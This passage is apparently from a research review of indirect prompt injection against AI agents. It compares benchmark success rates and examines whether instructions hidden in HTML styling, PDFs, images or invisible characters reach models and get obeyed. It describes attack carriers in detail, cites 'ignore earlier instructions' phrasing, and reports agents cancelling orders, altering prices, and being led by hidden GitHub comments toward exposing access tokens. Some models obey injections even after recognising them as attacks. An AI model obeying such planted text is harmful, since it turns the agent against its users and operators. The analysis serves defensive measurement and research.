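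An attacker can sometimes make up for missing information by practising. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of a vending machine in its office and a simulation of the AI agent that ran it. GPT-Red practised on the simulation, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

Many products also have separate filters that check what the model reads or does. The arena's organisers had these turned off, which makes sense for comparing models but overstates the risk for users of a product that has them. For Opus 4.6 as a computer-use agent, Anthropic's safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 tries from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the rate after 200 tries was 0% with or without the safeguards. Here, the kind of work the agent was doing mattered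 far more than the safeguards.

A score of zero also depends on who is attacking. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. Heaton reports that a researcher's targeted attack then worked about 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

### Figures for current models

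Three sets of results cover recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each measures something different:

| Model | OpenAI's internal test, average per attack (%) | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts (%) | FrontierBreach (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77 | 27.0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 4.8 | 10.0 |
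| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 10.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 4.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 2.4 |

The first column comes from attacks that GPT-Red generated. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The table shows the remainder, which is the share that succeeded. OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker of this kind, so Astra may resist GPT-Red's attacks better than other attackers'. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests from the card because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

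The figures for the two smaller GPT-6 models are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), as reported in 鲍's Chinese news article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. GPT-6 Luna's 4.20% is higher than the 2.94% that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna. The newer model isn't necessarily weaker, because OpenAI may have changed the attacks between the two tests. All these results predate OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which came out on 17 November.

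The second column uses 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its 2026 arenas. It gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios. Even with safeguards switched on, Astra's rate is 8.5%, 40 times the 0.21% from the internal test. The extra attempts explain only part of this gap, since 15 independent attempts at 0.21% each would give about a 3% chance of at least one success. The choice of attacks probably explains most of the rest.

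The figure for Opus 5 is from *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT consultancy ctsd. The article describes Astra's 8.5% as the share of tested scenarios the model fails, which is true only if the attacker gets 15 attempts. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had lower rates on what seems to be a smaller version of the same benchmark, so which attacks are selected matters even within one series of tests.

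The last column comes from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*. PromptArmor sells products for managing AI risks, so it benefits commercially when models look vulnerable. It also promotes the benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on leading models, which gives it a reason to choose attacks that work. PromptArmor adapted the test cases from GDPval, a set of professional tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, and based the attacks on ones its researchers had found in real products. The attacker's goals include data theft and ransomware.

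Across the first 21 models that PromptArmor tested, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon (2.4%) and Grok 4.5 (91.4%) is far too large to be chance. But the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are about four percentage points, which is too wide to tell from this benchmark which of the three is most robust. The two external tests also rank Astra and Opus 5 in opposite orders.

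Astra was much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three tests. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single rate, because the tests used different attacks and PromptArmor has no obvious reason to favour OpenAI's newer model.

### Does plain text suffice against current models?

Some readable plain-text attacks still work against current models. The most direct evidence is from Gong and colleagues, whose readable instructions worked fairly often against GPT-5.6 Sol, and occasionally against Claude Opus 5, when the attacker's goal was close to the user's task.

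The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is less direct, because Gray Swan's overall rates don't separate visible text from hidden text. But only about 10% of successful attacks in the first 2026 arena were labeled as encoded or hidden text, so most attacks in the benchmark are probably readable, and it would be surprising if none of them succeeded against Astra. The FrontierBreach rates show that some attacks work against Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, but not how many of those attacks a person could have read.

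But a typical readable instruction now fails against the best models. In Gong and colleagues' test, a single bare instruction with one of AgentDojo's original goals almost never worked against GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. To do much better, an attacker needs a goal that fits the user's task, wording that suits the model, or many tries.

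## Does hiding an instruction change how often models follow it?

None of the four published tests closest to this question compares the same instruction in hidden and visible form, so they don't answer it. Hiding makes no difference in one common case, when software reduces a page to plain text and keeps the hidden parts, because the model then can't tell hidden text from visible text. In other cases, models may follow hidden text less often, because the page's code can reveal the hiding or because the model reads the characters poorly.

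### The effect of the carrier

The quantity to measure is the effect of the carrier, which is the difference between two rates:

effect of the carrier = P(followed | reached, hidden) − P(followed | reached, visible)

Measuring the effect of hiding an instruction requires comparing how often a model follows the hidden and visible versions, with the same payload, task, model and page representation. For example, a tester could email an instruction to forward a file, using black text in some trials and white text on a white background in others. The tester would run many trials of each version, confirm that both reach the model, and count how often the model follows them. If it follows the white text 5% of the time and the black text 4% of the time, hiding the instruction has an effect of one percentage point.

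If the hidden and visible payloads differ, their wording could explain the whole gap in how often models follow them. If nobody checks that the hidden text reached the model, a low rate for it may only mean that the software dropped it. The definition excludes the effects of hiding at other steps, such as helping text get past a moderator.

A test's comparison group also limits what it can show. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a laboratory test at Forcepoint, a security company, which ran benign emails and emails with a hidden payload through a summarizer. Because the benign emails contained no instruction, the comparison can show that the injection changed the summaries but not what hiding it contributed.

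*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that changes one variable at a time. This is the right approach, but it measures the effect of hiding an instruction only if one of those variables is whether a person can see the text.

### Why the effect can be exactly zero

Many systems strip a page's markup before passing the text to the model. If the software keeps text that the page's styling hides, an instruction written in white produces the same string of characters as the same instruction written in black in the same place. The model receives identical input, so it is equally likely to follow the instruction in either case. Counts from two batches of runs might still differ slightly, because models usually pick their words partly at random, but the difference would average out to zero.

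If the software removes hidden text, or the model receives only a screenshot, an instruction written in white text never reaches the model, so we can't learn from the attack's failure how the model would have responded.

Hiding an instruction can change how often a model follows it only if the model's input contains some trace of the hiding, such as markup. A page's HTML can show that a sentence is in a comment or is styled to stay off the screen. A model may follow that sentence less often if it treats the markup as a sign of an attack, or more often if it treats text that only software can read as a message meant for it.

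Unusual characters are another sign that an instruction has been hidden. A model may fail to decode an instruction written in invisible characters, or may decode it and treat it as suspicious. In either case, hiding the instruction would make the model less likely to follow it.

### The same injections in four page forms

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 injections from real web pages, most of which were hidden on the original pages. They gave each page to 13 models in four forms and asked for a summary. The forms were extracted text, HTML, an accessibility snapshot, and the raw response, which is everything the server sent, including headers. The researchers read all 5,200 outputs to see whether the model had obeyed the injection.

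The last column below recalculates the rate after leaving out runs that ended in an error:

| Page form | Obeyed (%) | Errors (%) | Obeyed, excluding errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 3.9 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| HTML | 1.1 | 20.3 | 1.4 |
| Snapshot | 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Raw response | 0.2 | 25.8 | 0.3 |

Each form had 1,300 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 2.9% to 5.0% for extracted text and 0.6% to 1.8% for HTML. The real uncertainty is larger because the same 100 injections appear in every group.

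The errors happened because HTML and raw responses are long and overflowed some models' context windows, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Khodayari and colleagues warn that a low rate on these forms is therefore not evidence of resistance. But the errors explain only a small part of the gap. After excluding them, models still obeyed nearly three times as often with extracted text as with HTML. (This correction may be slightly too small, since long inputs caused the most trouble for small models, which were also the most likely to obey.)

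The researchers' explanation is that HTML, snapshots and raw responses preserve signs that the text is hidden, while extraction makes it look like ordinary content. If they are right, hiding an instruction makes models that read HTML less likely to follow it.

The experiment can't confirm this, because it changed the form of the page and not the visibility of the text. It didn't test the same instructions in a visible paragraph of the HTML page. If models had obeyed them 1.1% of the time there too, hiding would have had no effect, and the whole gap would have come from the form of the page. That is quite possible, because HTML surrounds the instruction with a lot of code, which might distract a model from any instruction, hidden or not.

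Some instructions may also have been lost in conversion. Headers are not part of a page's HTML or its extracted text, and a snapshot made from the rendered page may omit hidden elements. Khodayari and colleagues don't mention checking that each instruction survived. Lost instructions can't explain the result for raw responses, though, which contain everything and still had the lowest rate.

The results also depend heavily on weak models. With extracted text, the three small models obeyed in 24 of 300 runs (8.0%), about half of all the successes with that form. The two closed-source models obeyed in only 5 of their 800 runs across all forms, too few to show much about how the page form affects leading models.

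The closed-source models also pointed out the injection in their summaries in 25.1% of runs, and the small models did so in 4.8%. In six cases, a model recognized the malicious instruction and obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German. Signs that an instruction was hidden might therefore make a model suspicious without stopping it from obeying the instruction.

### BrowseSafe: text that appears in every page form

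*BrowseSafe++*, a benchmark from two universities and Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, does check that the injected text reaches the model. Each page comes as HTML, Markdown (text with light formatting), an accessibility snapshot and a screenshot. A language model checked that the injection appeared in all four. If it was missing from any, the researchers moved it elsewhere on the page and tried again, dropping the page after three failures.

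This makes comparisons between page forms much cleaner, but it tends to exclude hidden text, since text that a person can't see shouldn't appear in a screenshot. About 8% of the 38,675 injections are still labeled as hidden, including 486 in hidden form fields and 246 in HTML comments. It is unclear how a comment could pass the screenshot check, unless the labels don't always describe the final position or the check missed some cases.

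The researchers ran 15 models as agents on 9,175 of the attacked pages, and the models followed the injection in at least 11,035 of the 137,625 model-page combinations (8%). The paper doesn't break this rate down by placement, so hidden and visible text can't be compared. Separate rates wouldn't isolate the effect of hiding anyway, because the injections in hidden fields are worded differently from those in forum posts or paragraphs.

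However, the benchmark does show that models can follow an injection even when they can recognize the page as malicious. The researchers separately asked each model to classify the same pages as safe or malicious. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page as an attack. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.8%, and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%.

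These rates look high partly because the judge counted partial compliance, such as adopting an answer format the injection requested. In a separate test with seven agents, the original injections achieved the attacker's full goal in only 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks (2.05% for Sonnet 5). Still, the classification results weaken the argument that markup that reveals an injection protects models. A model can notice the markup when asked to look for attacks but fail to take it into account while working on a task.

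The page form also affected detection, even though every form included the injection. In Markdown, detection rates fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for three types of attack, including false claims about the model's role, but by only 4 points for blunt instructions to ignore earlier ones. This fits the idea that markup helps models recognize an injection, especially when its wording is less obvious. Cutting Markdown pages off at 40,000 characters may also have removed some injections, but that should have affected blunt instructions too, so it probably explains only a little of the drop.

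The original *BrowseSafe*, from November 2025, tests whether attacks are detected, not whether models follow them. It uses nine placements, five hidden and four visible. The researchers inserted the hidden attacks into elements such as comments. For the visible ones, they had a language model rewrite part of the page so that the attack matched its theme. Because visibility and wording changed together, either could explain a difference in detection between the two groups.

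According to The Decoder, Perplexity considers attacks that blend into realistic page content the biggest threat because they are harder to detect. A detector that reads the page's code may therefore be more likely to miss a well-written visible sentence than an invisible one.

### A social-web benchmark without a visible baseline

Guo and Wei (2026) report much higher success rates in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*. They tested systems that search a collection of documents and give the best matches to a model, which then answers the user's question. The collection contained 6,200 pages styled as social media posts, each with a matching control page. The models were older open ones with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and were prompted not to follow instructions in the documents.

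With no other defence in place, the success rates were as follows:

| Carrier | Attack success rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans (stretches of page text) | 34.0 | 27.0–41.0 |
| Text positioned off screen | 30.1 | 23.2–36.6 |
| Alternative text for images | 27.8 | 21.0–34.0 |
| Invisible characters | 23.2 | 17.5–29.0 |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6 | 7.2–12.4 |

The denominator is the number of queries, and an automatic detector decided whether the model had obeyed. (Guo and Wei say that people checked 1,200 of its decisions, but the breakdown they give adds up to 1,400. The detector agreed well with the human labels in either case.)

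The paper reports success rates by carrier but not by visibility. Without a rate for the visible pages, the 34.0% doesn't show whether hiding the instructions helped, hurt or made no difference. The benchmark seems to contain the pages needed for a proper comparison, with 3,090 visible variants and 3,110 hidden or off-screen variants.

Visible instructions worked at least sometimes in Guo and Wei's tests. Of the attacks that still succeeded after they added defences, 49% used commands in the visible body text. This is a share of successful attacks, not a success rate, and several of the defences remove or neutralize hidden text, which would itself raise the visible share.

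The rates also depend on both whether the hidden instruction reaches the model and whether the model follows it. An attack succeeds only if the search returns the page, the software keeps the hidden text when it splits the page into passages, and the model follows the instruction. The low rate for screen-reader labels may mean that models are less likely to follow instructions in them, but it could just as easily mean that the software often dropped the labels. The intervals for the other four carriers overlap considerably, so their order may be partly due to chance.

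Guo and Wei also tried their attacks on 2,350 real blog posts, product documents and forum pages. The original payloads succeeded 22.7% of the time and adaptive ones 28.9%. Changing only the payload made a difference of about 6 percentage points, which is similar to the gap between hidden spans and alternative text.

### Invisible characters

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models obey instructions written entirely in invisible characters. Graves asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to give a specific wrong answer, and collected 8,308 outputs. An output counted as obedient if it contained that wrong answer and not the correct one.

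Models almost never obeyed unless they had help:

- With no tools and no hint that hidden text was present, no model obeyed more than 1.1% of the time.
- With a tool for running code but still no hint, the rates were between 0% and 11%.
- With the tool and full instructions for decoding the text, the most susceptible models obeyed 98% to 100% of the time.

An attacker who controls only a web page or an email usually can't add decoding instructions to the developer's prompt. Graves therefore treats the rates with hints as a measure of what models can decode, and the rates without hints as a measure of how they respond spontaneously. The low rates seem to arise largely because models have trouble reading the hidden text. Once a model knew the text was there and could write a program to decode it, the rate rose sharply.

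The control questions contained no instruction, so this study also has no visible version to compare with. The comparison matters because 1.1% is not necessarily a low rate for an injection. Gong and colleagues found that bare, readable instructions with AgentDojo's original goals succeeded 0% to 2.2% of the time on models from 2026. Graves also had only about 90 runs per condition, so 1.1% is a single success, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

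The invisible characters probably still made a large difference in this test. Graves put the hidden instruction in the user's question, not in a tool output. A readable instruction there would look like part of the user's request, and models would presumably follow it most of the time. If so, hiding the instruction made models without a hint much less likely to follow it, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a web page or email.

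The results for hostile wording are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4's rate was lower when the hidden text told it to ignore its earlier instructions than when the text made a polite request (23.9% vs. 32.0%), but Claude Sonnet 4's rate was higher (59.6% vs. 43.7%). Graves suggests that the commanding tone may have made Sonnet more obedient. But the hostile version always came with full decoding instructions, while the average for the polite version includes runs with partial hints or none. This extra help could explain Sonnet's increase. It should have raised Opus's rate too, which makes Opus's decrease more notable.

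The 23.2% rate that Guo and Wei report for invisible characters seems to conflict with Graves's near-zero rates. Guo and Wei used weaker models, which may be less likely to resist injected instructions but should also be worse at decoding hidden text. A difference in the attacks is a more likely explanation. Guo and Wei group invisible characters with look-alike letters, and some of their payloads may have remained partly readable as ordinary text. A single rate for "invisible characters" is therefore not very informative, because the category can include both text that a model decodes easily and text that it can barely decode.

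### How large a proper test would have to be

A direct test would not need many runs to detect a large effect. If models followed a visible instruction 3% of the time and a hidden one 6% of the time, about 750 independent runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Khodayari and colleagues did 1,300 runs for each page form.

Small effects are much harder to detect. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attempts with encoded or hidden text succeeded 3.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% overall. Even a controlled test would need roughly 125,000 runs of each version to detect a true difference of that size, though a difference that small would hardly matter to an attacker.

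Most of the material needed to answer this question already exists. Guo and Wei could report their success rates separately for visible and hidden pages, if the two groups use the same payloads. Khodayari and colleagues could add a version of each HTML page in which the hidden sentence is an ordinary paragraph, and confirm that both versions fit in the model's context window.

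## What is missed when text is placed directly in a tool output?

A benchmark that puts planted text directly into a tool output can't measure how often that text would reach the model in real use. Software normally has to fetch a page, PDF or email, convert it into a form the model can take in, and often trim it. Any of these steps can remove text that people see or keep text that is hidden from them. Products handle these steps differently, so the same file can be dangerous in one and harmless in another.

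### Fetching, converting and trimming

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a web page AI search services read. They put unguessable codes in pages on their own servers and asked the services to quote them. No service could read content that appeared only after the page ran a script. xAI's service read just the first 0.5 MB of a page, and OpenAI's fetched some types of file but then discarded them. So if a forum loads its comments with a script, a planted comment could be visible to people but never reach the model.

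The services may also read an old version of a page, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse fetched pages to answer other users' questions. The answers can be out of date by 30 minutes to a day or more, so some agents may keep reading a planted comment for that long after a moderator deletes it.

Trimming also removes a lot of visible text. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a paper on training research agents, describes a web-reading tool that deletes navigation bars, sidebars, footers, links, images and any fragment of fewer than ten words. This tool would have removed the links from WASP's link attacks.

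The choice of program for converting HTML to plain text also matters. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) compared three widely used programs and found that 61% of pages made it into the resulting data with only one of the three. The study was about preparing training data, so it is only indirect evidence about agents.

### What each page representation keeps

Extracted text often includes words that the page's styling hides, but it tends to omit text stored outside the ordinary body of the page, whether or not a person could have seen that text.

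HTML keeps hidden text along with the code that hides it, but it is very long. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), one form field took more than 100 lines in HTML but only a few in an accessibility snapshot. If the software has to truncate the HTML, it loses anything near the end, visible or not.

An accessibility snapshot usually leaves out elements that the page hides from everyone, but it can include labels meant only for screen readers. It can also misrepresent which elements cover others, so an agent may receive text that is behind a dialog box. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that a snapshot or HTML may also include parts of the page that a person, or an agent working from images, would have to scroll to see.

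*SnapGuard* (2026) describes agents that work from screenshots alone, so text the browser doesn't draw can't reach them. But many agents use both screenshots and snapshots, and they still receive any hidden text the snapshot contains.

### The same file in different products

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) put an instruction into a PDF of a scientific paper, once in ordinary black text and twice in forms that a reader would overlook, and checked whether each version got through five ways of reading the file. The black text got through all five. Both hidden versions got through three, including ChatGPT. Neither got through the other two, one of which was the web version of Google's Gemini; both seem to read an image of the page. A tool from Mistral passed on the hidden text when it received the PDF itself, but not when it received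 an image of the page.

The visible instruction always arrived in this test, so hiding it could only make it less likely to arrive. But the test was small, and the products may have changed since 2025.

Liu and Ming (2026) ran a much larger test in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*. They identified 25 ways the text that software extracts from a PDF can differ from the page a person sees. Some involve hidden text, while others change the order or meaning of fully visible text. Between 9 and 22 of the 25 worked on each of 16 PDF-processing programs, and between 12 and 21 worked on each of seven commercial AI services.

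The researchers counted a discrepancy as working on a service if it affected at least one answer in ten tries. That is a low bar, but most of the results were consistent. In 161 of the 169 successful combinations of discrepancy, task and service, the discrepancy affected at least eight of the ten answers. In 1,260 control runs without the discrepancies, the false text never appeared in an answer.

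The number that worked also depended on how the user reached the model:

| Model | Developer's own API (of 25) | Another company's cloud (of 25) | Web chat (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | – | 0 for short files, 21 at 120 pages |

Gemini's web chat was unaffected by files of 1, 40 and 80 pages, probably because it read them as images. At 120 pages it seems to have switched to extracted text without notifying the user. The software that processes the file appears to matter more than the model. Three Claude models of very different ability, used through Anthropic's API, were vulnerable to the same 15 discrepancies.

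The planted text in these PDFs contained false claims but no instructions. The results therefore show that altered text often reaches a model and that the model usually treats it as true, but they don't measure how often a model would follow an instruction delivered the same way.

Office documents have similar problems. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examined ten programs that extract text from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. It found 19 places in the file formats where at least one program returned text that people can't see, and 12 where at least one left out text that people can see. In one example, a spreadsheet shows a budget of $1,000 because its formatting displays the figure in thousands, but the model receives the stored value of 1,000,000. Li tried five attacks of this general kind, none containing an instruction, on eight chat assistants and coding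 agents. Each product was misled by at least one attack.

Reading every file as images would avoid many of these discrepancies, but Li estimates that it costs roughly 100 times as much as extracting the text. Companies therefore have a strong reason to keep extracting text, at least from long documents.

On the code-hosting site GitHub, a project's maintainers see a formatted page, while most agents receive the raw text, including comments that the page never displays. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, replayed 43 attacks they had found on GitHub against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When the researchers removed the undisplayed comments first, no attack succeeded, because the instructions no longer reached the model.

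### CrackedPDFs: hidden text that always gets through

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) presents a controlled set of 29,322 PDFs made from 4,983 one-page documents, such as invoices and course handouts. Of these PDFs, 9,774 contain a hidden instruction and 19,548 are harmless. Many of the injected files have a harmless variant made from the same document, so a detector can't do well just by recognizing a type of document.

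The researchers used several PDF-reading programs only to check the files. They kept an injected file if software could extract the instruction and a scan of the rendered page didn't show it. The hidden text in every kept file therefore survives at least one kind of extraction, so the benchmark can't measure how often hidden text survives in general. It also has no visible versions of the instructions for comparison, and the researchers didn't test whether any model would follow them.

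The best detector Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested used both the structure of the PDF and its text. It caught 971 of 973 injected files in the test set and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. PromptGuard, an existing classifier that received only the extracted text, caught about 25% of the injected files. Thienpreecha and Subramanian argue that conversion to plain text removes evidence that a person couldn't have seen the instruction, such as its position and how it was drawn on the page. Khodayari and colleagues give a similar explanation for why models obeyed more injections in extracted text than in HTML.

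The comparison with PromptGuard is weak evidence for this, because the researchers trained the best detector on their own files and used PromptGuard as it was. A simple text-only model they also trained got a perfect score, apparently by recognizing phrases left over from how they generated the files. Detectors that used only the structure did poorly. The best detector also failed on one type of attack the researchers had left out of its training. It gave the injected file the higher score in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

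### When the model reads an image

An instruction in an image has to be legible to the model. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) added instructions to photographs and sent them to GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model. When the text was conspicuous, 12 wordings succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. The researchers then tested eight of the best wordings in much smaller text, making 800 attempts at each of five sizes. The instructions succeeded 303 times (38%) at the largest of these sizes, 80 times (10%) at the middle one and never at the smallest.

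They also tried three ways of blending the text into the background. The one they considered imperceptible to people succeeded at most 10% of the time. The other two reached 25% and 64%. The 64% was partly due to the wording, since a differently worded instruction with the same appearance succeeded 41% of the time. How well the text was hidden in each case is also unclear, because the researchers estimated the visual change from the pixels and didn't ask people what they noticed.

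*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found a similar size threshold in newer models. It turned 1,000 harmful requests into images and told four models to follow the text. At the smallest text size, 6 pixels, the models complied between 0.3% and 24% of the time. Compliance rose steeply up to about 10 pixels and then levelled off. Heavy blurring reduced compliance by 42% to 96%, depending on the model. Halving the contrast made little difference, but people can still easily read black text on a white background at half contrast, so this result is weak evidence about nearly invisible text.

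Both studies used single images, not agents working through a task, and in the second the user openly asked the model to follow the instructions in the image. The success rates therefore don't apply to agents that read screenshots, but instructions in a screenshot almost certainly need to be legible too.

If an agent reads extracted text, an attacker can make a sentence invisible to people without making it harder for the model to read. If the agent reads screenshots, the model sees the same pixels as a person, so most ways of hiding the sentence from people also make it harder for the model to read. Hiding text from people doesn't always hide it from the model, as the 64% result suggests, because a model may read faint text that people overlook.

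### Benchmark results apply to text that arrives

Most of the benchmarks described so far avoid these complications on purpose. Korgul and colleagues chose accessibility snapshots for TRAP partly to guarantee that the model would receive the planted text exactly as written, so their success rates apply only to text that reaches the model.

Keuper's main experiment has the same limitation. He first converted 1,000 papers to text, then added a sentence to each telling the model to rate the paper highly. GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 100% of the papers with the added sentence, up from 54% without it. If an author had hidden the sentence in the PDF, it would have had no effect on a reviewer whose software reads pages as images. A visible sentence would have reached the model whether the software extracted the text or read the pages as images, but the reviewer might have noticed it.

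When a test does include conversion, a low success rate can mislead in the other direction. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections with six planted instructions, five hidden and one visible. The agents followed none of them, but only four had reached the model, which recognized them as untrusted. The test therefore doesn't show how the model would have responded to the other two.

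Whether an instruction reaches the model can matter as much as whether the model obeys it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a visible instruction reaches the model in 90% of attempts and a hidden one in 60%. If the other steps are equally likely to succeed, the model would have to follow the hidden instruction 1.5 times as often when it arrives for both to have the same overall success rate. The hidden instruction could also arrive more often than the visible one, for example if the software trims a visible sidebar but keeps invisible text in the main article.

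A tester could use Chen and colleagues' method to measure these arrival rates without any attack. The tester could put one harmless code in a page's visible text and another in its hidden text, then check which codes each product can quote.

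## If plain text works, why is most injected text on the web hidden?

Most injected text on the public web is probably hidden because site owners put it there for software to read and don't want it to spoil the page for visitors. They control the page, so they can hide the text with almost no effort. The benchmarks test a different situation, in which an outsider writes the text and no person sees it. The amount of hidden text on the web is therefore weak evidence that hiding makes an attack more likely to work.

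### The survey of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, collected from earlier research and reports and expanded with synonyms. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers.

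The same phrases appear in tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had to exclude those matches. They grouped similar matches and inspected them by hand, but accepted every match in a response header (information a server sends with a page). Of 31,206 matches, they confirmed 15,387 as real injections, on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

Injections are therefore very rare. Common Crawl supplied 12,075 of them, or about 10 per million addresses. (Nakibly and Babo quote a rate of roughly 13 per million, which seems to include the results from Censys and Shodan.)

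The injections are also repetitive. 54 templates account for 95% of them, and one template appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. A custom header addressed to language models appears on almost as many hosts (1,017). The header probably contains that template each time, and perhaps one operator or one piece of software produced them all. The totals therefore don't show how many people independently decided to hide their text.

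### How much of the text could a person see?

About 70% of the injections (10,779) are in places a browser never displays: response headers (7,887), structured data written mainly for search engines (1,996), code comments (675) and page metadata (221).

The other 4,608 are in ordinary page elements, where a visitor might see them. In January 2026, the researchers loaded these pages in an automated browser and checked each injection:

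| Result | Injections |
|---|---|
| Hidden by the page's styling or layout | 2,703 |
| Visible | 236 |
| No longer on the page | 1,583 |
| Page could not be loaded | 86 |

The two hidden groups together contain 13,482 injections, or 87.6% of the total. Khodayari and colleagues report that 5.1% of the injections in page elements are visible, but their denominator includes injections whose visibility they couldn't check. Of the 2,939 they could check, 236 (8.0%) were visible. The visible share is higher when counted by page (about 11%) or by host (about 20%), presumably because some sites repeat the same hidden text many times.

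Even 8% may be too low, because two of the researchers' tests for hidden text can flag text that people can read. One counts text as hidden if its contrast with the background is below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for normal text. Mid-grey letters on white can fall just below that and still be easy to read.

Under the other test, text counts as hidden if it lies outside the visible part of the browser window. The description suggests this means the window before anyone scrolls, in which case a readable sentence at the bottom of a long page would count as hidden. The positions of the visible injections fit this reading, since most of them (69%) were at the top left of the page and hardly any were in footers.

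At least 1,358 injections, or 46% of those checked, were in text no more than one pixel high, which nobody could read, so at most 54% were visible. The visible share is probably much closer to 8%, since many injections were hidden in several ways at once, most often by combining tiny text, low contrast and an overlapping element.

The 1,583 injections that had disappeared by January add more uncertainty. If people remove visible injections more often than hidden ones, visible ones would be overrepresented in this group. If all of them had been visible, the visible share would be 40%.

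### Who writes the text, and why?

Site operators placed about 78% of the injections. Another 20% were in material that other people supply to a platform, such as job postings, and only 1.4% were in comments, forum posts and similar places.

Khodayari and colleagues inferred the authors' aims from the wording. An injection can have more than one aim, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Apparent aim | Injections | Share (%) | Hosts |
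|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 26.6 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 20.1 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 9.9 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1 | 10 |

The usual target is a scraper, a program that collects web pages in bulk. A shop that wants scrapers to produce nonsense has no reason to show the instruction to its customers. Nobody else moderates the shop's site, so it doesn't need to hide the text to keep it from being deleted. Sparing visitors therefore explains most of this hidden text better than avoiding removal does, although the researchers didn't ask the site owners why they hid it.

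Much of the injected text isn't really concealed. A response header named for AI systems is a natural place to leave a message for a machine. Site owners already use a robots.txt file to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, and most people never look at it.

Outside attackers have fewer ways to hide text, because someone who comments on another person's site usually can't add a header or change the page's styling. The survey doesn't break down visibility by author, so the 220 injections in user comments and posts on Common Crawl could account for most of the 236 visible ones or hardly any.

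On GitHub, however, anyone can hide text in comments that aren't displayed. Nakibly and Babo examined about 142.7 million issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments from August 2025 to September 2026. They found hidden text directed at AI in 2,281 of them. Two thirds of these were messages from projects to their own agents, and only 43 were attacks.

More than half of the attacks (24) targeted an agent that the project's maintainers ran, such as one that sorts new bug reports. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied the project first. In one case, a maintainer would have seen an ordinary bug report, while hidden text tried to make the project's agent expose an access token. This attacker had good reason to hide the instruction, since a maintainer who saw it could have closed the report or switched off the agent. The census looked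 only for hidden text, so it can't show what share of attacks on GitHub are hidden.

### What the searches miss

A search for known phrases mostly finds blunt instructions, which an author has the most reason to hide. In the survey, 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task outright. This is unsurprising, because many of the search phrases describe doing that.

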